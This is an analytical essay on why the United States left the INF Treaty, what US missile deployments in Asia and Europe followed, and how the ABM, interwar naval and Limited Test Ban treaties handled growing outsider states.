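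The law partly explains this silence. On the day the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it also suspended its treaty obligations with immediate effect. It could suspend them only in response to a material breach, which China, as a non-party, could not commit. The withdrawal clause was broader, and the United States could have cited China's build-up as an extraordinary event alongside Russia's cheating.

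Washington also had diplomatic reasons to leave China out. Trump's October announcement had dismayed European governments, which had little interest in giving up a treaty about their own security to help the United States in Asia. But they could agree that Russia had cheated. After German Chancellor Angela Merkel and others pressed their views, Trump gave Russia 60 days to comply, and by February all the NATO allies supported the exit. Naming China as a reason to leave would have weakened that support. It would also have undercut the offer to Russia, because Russia could no longer have saved the treaty just by destroying its own missiles.

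The notice is therefore good evidence of the legal ground for withdrawal but poor evidence of the motive. Two days before the notice, Pranay Vaddi reported in *Leaving the INF Treaty Won't Help Trump Counter China* (2019), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that American officials were calling China the major reason for leaving. Vaddi opposed the exit, so he had no incentive to offer a better justification for it. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary also reported that some officials considered China more important than Russian cheating.

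### Did the United States need land-based missiles in Asia?

If only land-based missiles could have countered China, the treaty was a serious handicap, and officials had a strong reason to want out. The best case for land-based missiles was that they would be cheap and hard to destroy. China's missiles could strike airfields and threaten ships thousands of kilometers from its coast, but a truck carrying missiles can hide, move after firing and cost far less to lose than a destroyer. James Carafano (2018), in *Trump's INF Treaty Termination Puts China on Notice*, argued that the treaty hamstrung Washington in Asia while China faced no limits.

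But General Selva told Congress in 2017 that "There are no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy due to our compliance." The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF Treaty* quotes him and adds that the Pentagon had thousands of sea- and air-launched cruise missiles that the treaty permitted. Selva was the country's second-highest military officer and a critic of Russia's conduct, so his testimony carries weight. However, he was speaking only of current requirements, and China's force was still growing. Planners who had worked under a ban for 30 years also may not have asked for weapons they could not have. Admiral Harris, who would have commanded US forces in a war with China, did consider the treaty a problem.

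Vaddi's cost figures, in 2016 dollars, allow a rough comparison. Each figure in the table includes the launcher, aircraft or ship and one full load of missiles.

| Weapon | Missiles in one load | Total cost | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II ballistic missile on its launcher | 1 | $25 million | $25 million |
| B-1B bomber with JASSM-ER cruise missiles | 24 | $430 million | $18 million |
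| Destroyer with Tomahawk cruise missiles | 90 | $1.9–2.1 billion | $21–23 million |

On these figures the land-based missile is the most expensive of the three, and the bomber and destroyer can also do other jobs. But the Pershing II was a ballistic missile that cost $10.7 million without its launcher, and a land-based cruise missile could be cheaper. A Tomahawk cruise missile cost about $1.2 million, so putting one on the same launcher would cut the total to about $15.5 million. A truck that carried several would cost even less per missile.

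Cheap cruise missiles would need bases close to China. Guam, the only American territory Vaddi considers suitable, is nearly 3,000 km away, and no existing American cruise missile could fly that far. The United States would probably have had to develop a new ballistic missile for Guam, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) estimated that one similar to the Pershing II would take at least five years to deploy. Guam is only about 30 miles long and 10 wide, which leaves little room to hide missile trucks, and Chinese aircraft already practiced bombing runs against it.

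No ally had agreed to provide anything closer. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan called the American exit "undesirable," and by custom a base there would have needed the local governor's consent. By some estimates, South Korea had recently lost more than $7 billion to Chinese retaliation for accepting an American battery that could only shoot missiles down. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines was seeking Chinese investment. Australia was friendlier, but much of China is more than 5,500 km from any part of Australia, beyond the range of any INF missile. In November 2018 several senators introduced a bill to block funding for new INF-range missiles until the administration named an ally willing to take them.

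Supporters of withdrawal could answer that no ally would discuss bases for a missile the United States could not legally build. That is fair, but it means the benefit of leaving depended on negotiations that had not yet happened. In the meantime, the Navy had four converted submarines that could each carry 154 Tomahawks, or 616 in all. Submarines are much harder to find than ships, or than trucks on a small island. The Navy was also adding room for up to 28 more Tomahawks on each new attack submarine from 2019.

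Vaddi also warned that new American missiles could leave the United States worse off. China already had the factories, trained crews and territory to win a race in land-based missiles. It might also fear an attack on its nuclear missiles, which are mobile and hard to tell from conventional ones, and put them on higher alert in a crisis. An ally that hosted American missiles might demand a veto over their use and exercise it to stay out of a war.

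The critics had the stronger military argument in 2019, at least for the next several years. Land-based missiles would have been useful in Japan or the Philippines, but they were not available there, and permitted weapons could serve many of the same purposes sooner. The exit therefore looks unwise as a response to China, but China could still have been the motive, because governments often act on military arguments that turn out to be weak.

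### How much did China matter to the American decision?

American leaders named China often enough in campaign-style remarks, a fact sheet and conversations with analysts to make it a plausible motive for leaving the treaty. But they left it out of the formal notice, the one document in which they had to give a legal reason. Governments looking for a pretext usually put the invented reason in that notice. If either state was a pretext, it was more likely Russia, whose cheating gave officials worried about China a respectable reason to leave.

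The timing, though, suggests that Russia was the cause. China had been adding missiles steadily since the 1990s without prompting the United States to leave the treaty, and most of the expansion of its DF-26 force came after 2018. Russia deployed the 9M729 in December 2016, and the American review, sanctions and ultimatum all followed within two years. But neither country's missiles explain why Trump dropped the December 2017 policy ten months later. Bolton's arrival in the White House and the administration's general dislike of international commitments explain it better. *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* (2019) lists the INF Treaty as one of four agreements that the administration said in October 2018 it would leave. Krepon attributed the decision to a desire for American freedom of action and a deep distrust of treaties.

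The treaty permitted sea- and air-launched weapons, which the United States could have deployed in response to both China and Russia. This also weakens the case that China's missiles ended the treaty, for the reasons Selva and Vaddi gave, but it weakens the case that Russia's violation did so too. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, had said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. But Russia, unlike China, had broken a promise, and Mattis feared that tolerating this would erode other arms control agreements as well.

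The United States would almost certainly not have left in 2019 if Russia had complied. Bolton's 2011 argument had not persuaded any administration by itself, and European allies would have opposed an exit over China alone. The Trump administration also offered twice, in December 2017 and again in its withdrawal notice, to keep the treaty if Russia destroyed its missiles. These offers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Russia had denied the violation for years and Washington could expect it to refuse. Trump had also announced the exit before the second offer. Still, if Russia had accepted, he would have had no legal ground for leaving that his allies recognized.

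It is much harder to say whether the United States would have stayed in the treaty if China had been weak. Obama stayed despite Russia's violation, but Russia deployed the missile only in the last weeks of his presidency. Trump objected to being "unilaterally bound" while Russia cheated, and Bolton had wanted to leave in any case. Both would probably have felt the same if China had owned no missiles.

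China's missiles made leaving the INF Treaty more attractive to the United States, but Russia's violation ended it, helped by a US administration that was ready to leave. We can be highly confident that China's missiles alone would not have been enough. It is only somewhat more likely than not that the United States would have left even without them.

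## Did leaving the INF Treaty correct the imbalance?

The slow and limited US deployment in Asia after the INF Treaty ended in August 2019 suggests that the treaty was not the main thing keeping the United States from answering China's missiles. The first launcher for missiles of the banned class arrived in Asia in April 2024. By late 2026 the US Army had placed launchers in the Philippines and Japan, but neither country had agreed to host them permanently. The United States had also dropped a plan to send some to Germany.

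### What the United States built

On August 18, 2019, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a ground launcher on an island off California. In December it tested a ballistic missile. Both missiles flew more than 500 km.

The Army then developed the Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher with four tubes. It fires the Tomahawk, which can fly at least 1,600 km, and the SM-6, a shorter-range missile used against aircraft and ships. A full battery has four launchers and can fire 16 missiles before reloading. The Navy had used Tomahawks since the 1980s, so the Army needed a launcher and trained crews but not a new missile.

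The Dark Eagle took longer because almost everything about it was new. A rocket accelerates an unpowered glider to at least five times the speed of sound, and the weapon has a range of more than 1,700 miles (about 2,700 km), according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. The Army had planned to field the first battery in 2023, but Judson (2023) reported in *US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year's end* that tests had turned up problems. Judson (2025) reported in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* that the battery would soon have its full load of eight missiles.

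More than a year later, in November 2026, Frank Lozano, the general in charge of Army munitions, said the battery was "fully fielded," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Eastman (2026) reports in *Army* that second and third batteries are on the way.

The Dark Eagle does not remove the need for allied bases, because a missile fired from Guam might fall just short of the Chinese mainland. The United States may not have needed to leave the treaty to build the Dark Eagle, since the ban arguably did not cover gliders. The Typhon better shows what leaving allowed, because the treaty clearly banned launching Tomahawks from trucks.

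Leaving the treaty also let the Army extend the range of its new Precision Strike Missile, which it had designed to stay just under 500 km. *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (Woody, 2026) attributes the Army's recent missile and rocket upgrades largely to China's arsenal.

### The Philippines

The US Army brought a Typhon missile system to the northern Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there afterward. Philippine politics had changed since Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded President Duterte in 2022, and Chinese ships were confronting Philippine ones over disputed reefs in the South China Sea. In January 2025 Marcos offered to return the launchers if China gave up its claims to Philippine waters and stopped harassing Filipino fishermen. China did not accept, and the launchers stayed.

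In February 2026 the United States said it would send more missile launchers to the Philippines (Gomez 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*). The treaty would have allowed some of the American launchers there, because the Marines have also brought an anti-ship missile with a range of less than 200 km. In May 2026 the US Army fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon launcher during a drill in the Philippines (Chavez 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*).

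The deployment is formally temporary. A 2014 agreement lets American forces use Philippine bases but does not give them a permanent one, so Army units rotate through the country. But a launcher that arrived for one exercise was still there two years later, so the deployment is lasting in practice. Experts quoted in Sampson's *The US Army's quiet rotation in the Philippines* (2026) suggest its low profile may be deliberate. *The Philippine Missile Crisis* (Chávez, 2025) calls the deployment an escalation that could hurt Filipinos most of all.

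### Japan

Japan has been more cautious. The US Army first brought a Typhon to Japan in September 2025, for an exercise at the American base at Iwakuni. China protested immediately, according to *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan* (Chavez, 2025). The Army brought the system back in June 2026, this time to Kanoya, a Japanese naval air base on the southern island of Kyushu, for exercises that ran until September.

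The United States did not take the Typhon home afterwards. In late September the Japanese government announced that it would be stored at Kadena, a large American air base on Okinawa. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said it would not stay permanently and that no unit would be stationed there to operate it, according to Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*. It had arrived by October 23, but Japanese officials would not say how many launchers had come, according to *美军“堤丰”系统运抵日本冲绳嘉手纳基地* (2026), a summary of Japanese reporting by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

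A stored launcher cannot fire until its crew flies in. But Kadena is about 800 km from Shanghai, well within the Tomahawk's range, and Koizumi said storing the system there would help American forces deploy quickly. Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026) reported that Kadena's mayor, Hiroshi Toyama, noted that the government had set no end date and feared that storage would become a permanent deployment.

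Japan is also building its own long-range missiles, including an anti-ship missile with a range of about 1,000 km. Japan was never a party to the INF Treaty, so it could have done this even if the United States had stayed in it.

### Allies that said no

The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put conventional missiles in Asia, ideally within months. Within days, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, ruled out hosting them. South Korea's defense ministry said it had not discussed the idea with Washington and had no plans to.

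Australia has since allowed short visits. In July 2025 the US Army fired an SM-6 from a Typhon launcher there and brought a Dark Eagle launcher for the same exercise. These visits gave crews practice but did not put China within range of either weapon, because Darwin, on Australia's north coast, is more than 4,000 km from the Chinese mainland.

One argument for withdrawal was that allies would discuss basing the missiles only once they were legal. This was partly right, since Manila and Tokyo accepted launchers that did not exist in 2019. But Manila's decision owed at least as much to Duterte's departure and the South China Sea dispute as to the end of the treaty. Neither government has publicly promised to let the United States fire the missiles in a war over Taiwan, and that permission would matter more than where the launchers are kept in peacetime.

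### How does the American force compare with China's?

The table compares Pentagon estimates of China's ballistic missile launchers with a hypothetical American force with one full Typhon battery in the Philippines and another in Japan.

| Launchers | 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese medium-range ballistic | 150 | 300 |
| Chinese intermediate-range ballistic | 200 | about 300 |
| American Typhon in Asia (assumed) | 0 | 8 |

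On these figures, China added about 250 launchers while the United States added eight. The American figure could be too high or too low, but even 24 launchers would barely narrow the gap. The eight American launchers could fire 32 missiles before reloading, and the Dark Eagle battery, with its home base in Washington State, would add eight more missiles. By Adams's count, China had 2,150 medium-range, intermediate-range and ground-launched cruise missiles in 2025.

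The Typhon force is also small compared with the weapons the United States already had. A destroyer with a full load of 90 Tomahawks carries nearly as many as six Typhon batteries. The batteries draw on the same stock of Tomahawks as the Navy. A new launcher gives commanders another place to fire from, but it adds no firepower in a long war if the country runs short of missiles.

But the United States does not need to match China's number of launchers. China's missiles have to cover many air bases and ports, while a few American launchers could threaten ships crossing the Taiwan Strait or passing between Taiwan and the Philippines. China would have to use time and missiles to hunt for them. A few dozen launchers that survived the first days of a war could be useful against those ships. Eight might not be enough, especially if half were in a warehouse at a base that China would probably attack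 early.

### How China responded

In August 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States put these missiles in the region. He advised Japan, South Korea and Australia to be prudent. China has since repeatedly demanded the removal of the Typhon. Sputnik reported that in October 2026 the foreign ministry called it a strategic offensive weapon and accused Japan of "remilitarization".

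These protests are weak evidence of the Typhon's military value, because China also punished South Korea for hosting a purely defensive American battery. Supporters of the deployment can take the protests as a sign that the Typhon worries Chinese planners, but Beijing may object mainly to closer ties between its neighbors and Washington.

The fear that American launchers would provoke a Chinese missile race has not clearly come true either. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's DF-26 force grew from 16–30 launchers in 2018 to 200 in 2020, years before the first Typhon reached Asia. By Adams's count, China's total stock of missiles below intercontinental range did not grow between 2024 and 2025, after the Typhon had arrived. China seems to have been following a plan made before the treaty ended. It could still react to the Typhon, since new missile units take years to form.

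Sevriuk and Fenin (2026) report in *Остров невывезения* that Moscow considers the launchers in Japan a threat to Russian cities and is planning military countermeasures.

### What happened in Europe?

After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until the United States did so there. NATO gave this moratorium little weight because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The promise still gave Russia some reason to hold back other missiles and to avoid admitting that it had deployed the 9M729.

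In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) reports that the missile carried 36 inert projectiles in that attack but could carry up to six nuclear warheads, with a range of about 3,500 km. The INF Treaty would have banned it. The US government says Russia based it on the RS-26, which Russia had tested while the treaty was in force.

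On August 4, 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered Russia bound by the moratorium. It cited American deployments, including the Typhon in the Philippines. Three days earlier, President Putin had said that the Oreshnik was in production and that Russia and Belarus had chosen sites for it, which suggests that the American deployments were more a pretext than a cause. Ukrainian officials later said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If the distance is accurate, it contradicts Russia's claim that the missile's range was under 500 km.

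Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield near Krichev, in eastern Belarus, as the likely Oreshnik base. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, 2026). That October the Russian state agency RIA Novosti also described the Oreshnik as deployed there (*В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник*, 2026). Some details were still in dispute at the end of November, according to Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026).

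In July 2024 the Biden administration said it would respond by temporarily stationing a unit with Typhon launchers in Germany while European countries developed their own missiles. By May 2026 the Trump administration had effectively shelved the plan, and the German defense minister, Boris Pistorius, complained of a gap in Germany's defenses, as Höller (2026) reported in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*.

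Politico reported in June that Pentagon officials feared a Russian reaction and worried about depleted weapons stocks. Europe Sun's *US backs out of Germany-Tomahawk missile deal over Russia fears* relays both reasons from the Russian state outlet RT, which had an interest in the story, but *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, also mentions the fear of a Russian reaction. If the report is right, the United States held back its own missiles partly to avoid provoking Russia, after leaving the INF Treaty over Russian cheating.

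Germany has since decided to buy Tomahawks and station them at home, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in July that Washington had approved the sale. But internal documents put the first delivery in 2031, two years later than planned, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). Six European countries are also jointly developing long-range missiles, but a German official would not promise reporters that any would be ready before 2030. Russia already has INF-range missiles in service in Europe, and the American missiles meant to balance them are still years away.

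The American exit is not to blame for all of this, since Russia was already cheating before 2019. But if the treaty had still been in force, Russia would have had to break it or leave it first to openly produce the Oreshnik and move it to Belarus, which the treaty also bound.

### Was the treaty the real obstacle?

The United States put none of these missiles in Asia between August 2019 and April 2024, although no treaty prohibited it from doing so. The obstacles were the time needed to build the missiles and the reluctance of allies to host them. Vaddi had predicted both, but expected the Philippines to be less willing than it was.

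Defenders of the exit can reply that any new weapon takes years to field, so a later withdrawal would only have delayed the Typhon. They are right, and the first five years are therefore a poor measure of the exit's eventual value. But the same delay means that leaving the treaty in 2019 could not have quickly countered China's missiles. The small number of launchers since 2024 is harder to excuse, because the Typhon used an existing missile and the legal barrier had been gone for years.

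People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether leaving the treaty worked, because they want different things from the missiles. Those who expected the United States to match China's force have to conclude that it failed, while those who wanted a few launchers on the islands nearest Taiwan can point to progress and to more batteries on the way. How useful those launchers would be in a war depends largely on what Manila and Tokyo would allow, and neither government has had to decide.

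## Which other treaties faced a growing outsider, and which survived?

Outsiders had put pressure on arms control long before the INF Treaty ended. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, it blamed the weapons programs of states and groups outside the treaty. In the 1930s, the parties to two naval treaties responded to an outsider's shipbuilding without leaving, as the treaties allowed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest survivor, since no party left while France and China continued testing in the atmosphere.

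### The ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It allowed each country to defend only two small areas against long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The two countries reduced this to one area each in 1974. Neither could defend its whole territory. A country with a good national defense might be tempted to strike first and rely on that defense to stop a weakened retaliation, while its rival would build more missiles to get through.

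The treaty had two parties until the Soviet Union broke up. The United States sent its notice of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, but by then Russia was the only one of the four with nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the notice of withdrawal that the United States gave on December 13, 2001. The United States relied on the usual withdrawal clause, with six months' notice. The extraordinary events it cited were the efforts of "a number of state and non-state entities" to acquire weapons of mass destruction and some states' development of long-range missiles to deliver them. The notice named no country and described US relations with Russia as cooperative. President George W. Bush said the same day that the greatest threats came from terrorists and "rogue states" rather than from "other big powers in the world,"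 which seems to leave out China.

Unlike in the INF case, Russia could not have removed Bush's stated reason for leaving the ABM Treaty by changing its own forces. It also could not contest that reason, because the treaty had no procedure for reviewing it, according to ASIL's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a legal discussion from that year.

American interest in missile defense was much older than the threat Bush described, and the official purpose of such a defense had changed several times. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a light national defense against the small missile force he expected China to build. Two years later Richard Nixon changed the system's main purpose to protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack. Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, and in 1985 his officials tried to reinterpret the treaty to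 allow more testing. After the Soviet collapse, supporters cited threats from Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Support continued as the named enemy changed, so supporters probably had reasons that didn't depend on any one enemy.

The outside threat did grow shortly before the United States left the ABM Treaty. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defense as soon as the technology allowed. The attacks of September 11, 2001, are weaker evidence, although Bush relied on them heavily. The hijackers used airliners, which a missile defense could not have stopped, and the plan to leave predated the attacks. Bush said he had discussed moving beyond the treaty with President Putin over many months. Russian legislators had prepared for an American exit even earlier, in a law of April 2000 that made such an exit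 a ground for Russia to leave START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) prints the law.

The United States could not have met the new threat under the treaty as it stood, which banned defending the whole country against even one missile. The limit of 100 interceptors was high enough, since the American system had only 44 by 2017, in Alaska and California. An amendment changing where interceptors could stand and what they could protect might have allowed a system of that size. The Clinton administration asked for one in 2000, but Russia refused, partly because it feared that a small system could grow into a large one. Bush also wanted more than a small system, and in the withdrawal notice the United States stated that it had to defend its forces abroad and its allies as well as its own territory.

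By 2001 the ABM Treaty also gave Washington little in return. Its main benefit to the United States was that it barred Moscow from building a national missile defense, which Russia could not have afforded anyway. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which, "unlike other nuclear powers," could get through missile defenses. Russia retaliated mainly by abandoning START II the day after the American withdrawal took effect.

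Outsiders were a more important cause of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty than of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty, but they were probably not enough alone. President Clinton faced the same North Korean missile program, but in September 2000 he put off the decision to deploy a missile defense and stayed in the treaty. President Bush already wanted the defense when he took office, and the outsiders gave him a reason for leaving that did not require a quarrel with Russia.

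### Writing the outsider into the treaty

The naval treaties between the world wars had more than two parties. In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The same five signed another treaty in London in 1930, but Part III, which capped the total tonnage of smaller warships, bound only three of them. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a copy of the text on a naval history website, gives these caps:

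| Tons allowed on December 31, 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

France and Italy stayed out of Part III because Italy wanted a fleet equal to France's and France would not agree. Their rivalry affected Britain, which needed enough ships in the Mediterranean to match any likely enemy because its sea route to India ran through there. Hall's 1982 Oxford thesis, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, finds that the rivalry had no effect on Japan or the United States.

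The negotiators dealt with this problem in Article 21, an escalator clause. If a party believed that new ships built by an outsider had "materially affected" its security, it had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which category and why. It could then exceed its cap without their consent, and the other two could each make a proportionate increase in the same category. This right to match prevented any party from using an outsider as an excuse to overtake the others, but it also meant that a rivalry in the Mediterranean could lead to more warships in the Pacific.

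Britain first spent almost a year trying to bring France and Italy in. By March 1931 it had a draft under which both would stop building large cruisers and put off the question of equality until the treaty expired. France would keep 81,989 tons of submarines, far more than any party was allowed. Britain accepted this under protest and agreed not to use Article 21 for the time being.

France was also worried about Germany, an outsider whose navy the 1919 peace treaty limited separately. Germany was building a small but heavily armed "pocket battleship," and the draft raised the French battleship allowance so that France could respond. The deal collapsed within weeks, after France claimed the right to start replacing old ships that Britain and Italy had expected it to keep. News of a planned customs union between Germany and Austria made France even more cautious. Hall blames France for the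 breakdown but leaves open whether it had acted in bad faith.

### How the parties used the 1930 clause

Britain waited until July 1936 to invoke Article 21, when it told the other two parties that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its cap. Destroyers hunt submarines, and non-parties in Europe had started or planned more than 70 submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Britain's destroyers were also aging, and over three years only 27 new ones were due to replace 117 that were reaching the end of their official lives.

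The United States then announced that it would keep the same amount. Britain's increase was about 27% of its destroyer cap, and 27% of Japan's smaller cap was about 28,000 tons. Japan proposed to use that allowance to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*, a newspaper report from that September.

Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the category Britain had chosen, so the submarines needed a separate justification. The Americans suggested that Japan itself invoke the article, and in December Japan agreed. Turner and Dooman, two State Department officials, recorded that Washington replied by accepting Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, on condition that it used Article 21.

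By then the outsider barely figured in the discussion. On December 17 the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the House of Commons that Britain would also use the article to keep five old cruisers. According to Hansard (1936), the record of parliamentary debates, he cited the worsening international situation and did not mention any ship built by a non-party. The Americans had already told him they would not object.

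These increases were less dramatic than they sound. The caps applied to each fleet as it stood on December 31, 1936, the day the treaty expired, and the parties used the clause to keep old ships they would otherwise have scrapped rather than to build new ones. Still, the New Zealand Herald worried at the time that a safeguard for the Mediterranean had become "an instrument of disquiet" in the Pacific.

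The system ended because Japan, a party to the 1930 treaty, refused to renew it, not because of France or Italy. Many Japanese officers and nationalists resented having a lower cap than the United States and Britain, and Hall thinks this resentment helped to discredit the politicians who had accepted the cap. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Article 21 only allowed for compensating a party for an outsider's ships, so it offered no remedy when a party itself no longer wanted the limits.

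### The battleship limit of 1938

The United States, France, Britain and four British dominions and territories signed a weaker treaty in March 1936 that did not cap the size of any fleet. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that it limited the size and guns of individual ships, capped battleships at 35,000 tons, and required each party to announce its building plans in advance.

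The negotiators expected trouble from Japan and wrote several adjustments into the treaty. The limit on battleship guns was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by April 1, 1937. Japan did not, and the limit rose. Under Article 25, if a non-party ordered, built or acquired a ship above the limits, a party could notify the others of the departure it thought necessary. The parties then had to consult, and after three months each could depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. Hall writes that such clauses "appeared to offer loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through."

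Britain also tried to reduce the number of outsiders by signing separate treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1937, which extended most of the same limits to them. The Soviet Union insisted on exempting its Far Eastern fleet because Japan was not bound, so Japan's absence had already weakened the limits on another country.

On February 5, 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about reports that it was building oversized battleships. They warned that they would treat the reports as true unless Japan explicitly denied them, according to a chronology on the online archive ibiblio. Japan refused to answer. It had in fact started building one three months earlier, the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

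But the three governments did not know this, and Article 25 required an actual or authorized ship. Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted in a telegram on March 8 that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances and did not require proof of an illegal ship. But Article 26 let a party change only its building program for the current year and left the size limit in place. Pierrepont Moffat, a senior State Department official, recorded that the navy wanted to use Article 25, act alone and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and lift only the limits that the United States meant to exceed.

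Britain and the United States chose Article 25 and gave notice at the end of March, treating Japan's silence as sufficient evidence. France would not invoke the clause unless another European country exceeded the limit, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. The same newspaper report quotes Japanese naval circles as saying that larger American ships would compel Japan to build larger ones, but this was a pretext, since the *Yamato* was already under construction.

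The United States at first wanted no new limit. At talks in London on April 12, which Ambassador Joseph Kennedy reported to Washington, the French feared that without a ceiling the continental navies would start building larger ships. The British, who had their own treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union to protect, argued that even a high limit was better than none. In May the Americans offered a choice between a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest they would accept, and no limit for anyone.

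The three governments signed a protocol on June 30 setting the battleship limit at 45,000 tons. Britain and Germany signed a similar one the same day, and the Soviet Union followed in July. The British navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the limit was higher than his government had wanted, according to Hansard (1938). He said Britain would keep its new battleships to 40,000 tons for the time being and asked the other European powers to do the same.

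### Did the clause save the naval treaty or empty it?

The clause preserved most of the treaty. Only the limit on battleship size changed, rising by 29%, while the 16-inch gun limit, the limits on other types of ship and the exchange of building plans all stayed in force. The required consultation gave Britain and France time to lobby the United States, and Hull said British arguments were a large part of the reason it agreed to any ceiling. France got what it most needed, a limit that still applied to Germany.

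But the Americans had chosen the 45,000-ton limit by studying what they needed, and they later built the *Iowa* class to that size. A limit set at what the strongest party already wants to build mainly restrains the other parties. The limit also had no effect on Japan, whose new ships were more than a third larger. Hall judges that the naval agreements of the later 1930s did not change their signatories' behavior, because the agreements let governments do what they wanted.

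That verdict is slightly too harsh. After war in Europe broke up the treaty system, the US Navy designed battleships of about 60,000 tons, which suggests that the 45,000-ton limit had restrained it somewhat, although the war had also changed what the navy wanted. The 1938 protocol operated normally for only 14 months, too short a time to show whether the parties would have had to raise the limit again once they learned the *Yamato*'s true size.

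The clause therefore preserved the agreement among the parties but removed most of its restraint on the United States. Before the treaty took effect, British diplomats had feared worse. A telegram from American officials, published by the U.S. State Department, described a British plan to warn Japan that construction that triggered the clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground." That did not happen in 1938, because Britain and France cared more about keeping a ceiling than about how high it was.

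### Why the test ban survived

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty and then opened it to all countries. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories. France and China did not sign. France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974, and China carried out more than 20 over its western desert between 1964 and 1980.

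The test ban survived even though China, one of the states outside it, grew much stronger. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first nuclear test. It fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and had missiles that could reach the American mainland by the early 1980s. A growing non-party is therefore not enough on its own to end a treaty.

The main reason it didn't is that the parties tested heavily underground, which the treaty allowed as long as the radioactive debris stayed within their own borders. The United States, which stopped testing in 1992, and the Soviet Union each carried out hundreds of underground tests. Both designed new generations of warheads under the treaty.

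The parties also had no particular need to test in the air because China had done so. To deter China, the superpowers needed weapons that worked and could survive an attack, and they already had thousands. An American test would not have undone what Chinese scientists learned from their own. By contrast, governments could at least argue for matching an outsider's missiles or battleships with the same kind of weapon.

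The physicist Edward Teller, a critic of the treaty, told the Senate in 1963 that the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop missile defenses, because underground tests could not fully show how a nuclear explosion high in the air would affect radars and incoming warheads. This was a serious objection, and the American military supported the treaty only with safeguards. The government promised an active underground program, well-funded laboratories, better detection of foreign tests, and facilities for resuming atmospheric tests quickly. The last promise made it less risky to wait and see what China would do. If the Chinese program had produced a surprise that required atmospheric tests, the United States could have given three months' notice of withdrawal and used those facilities.

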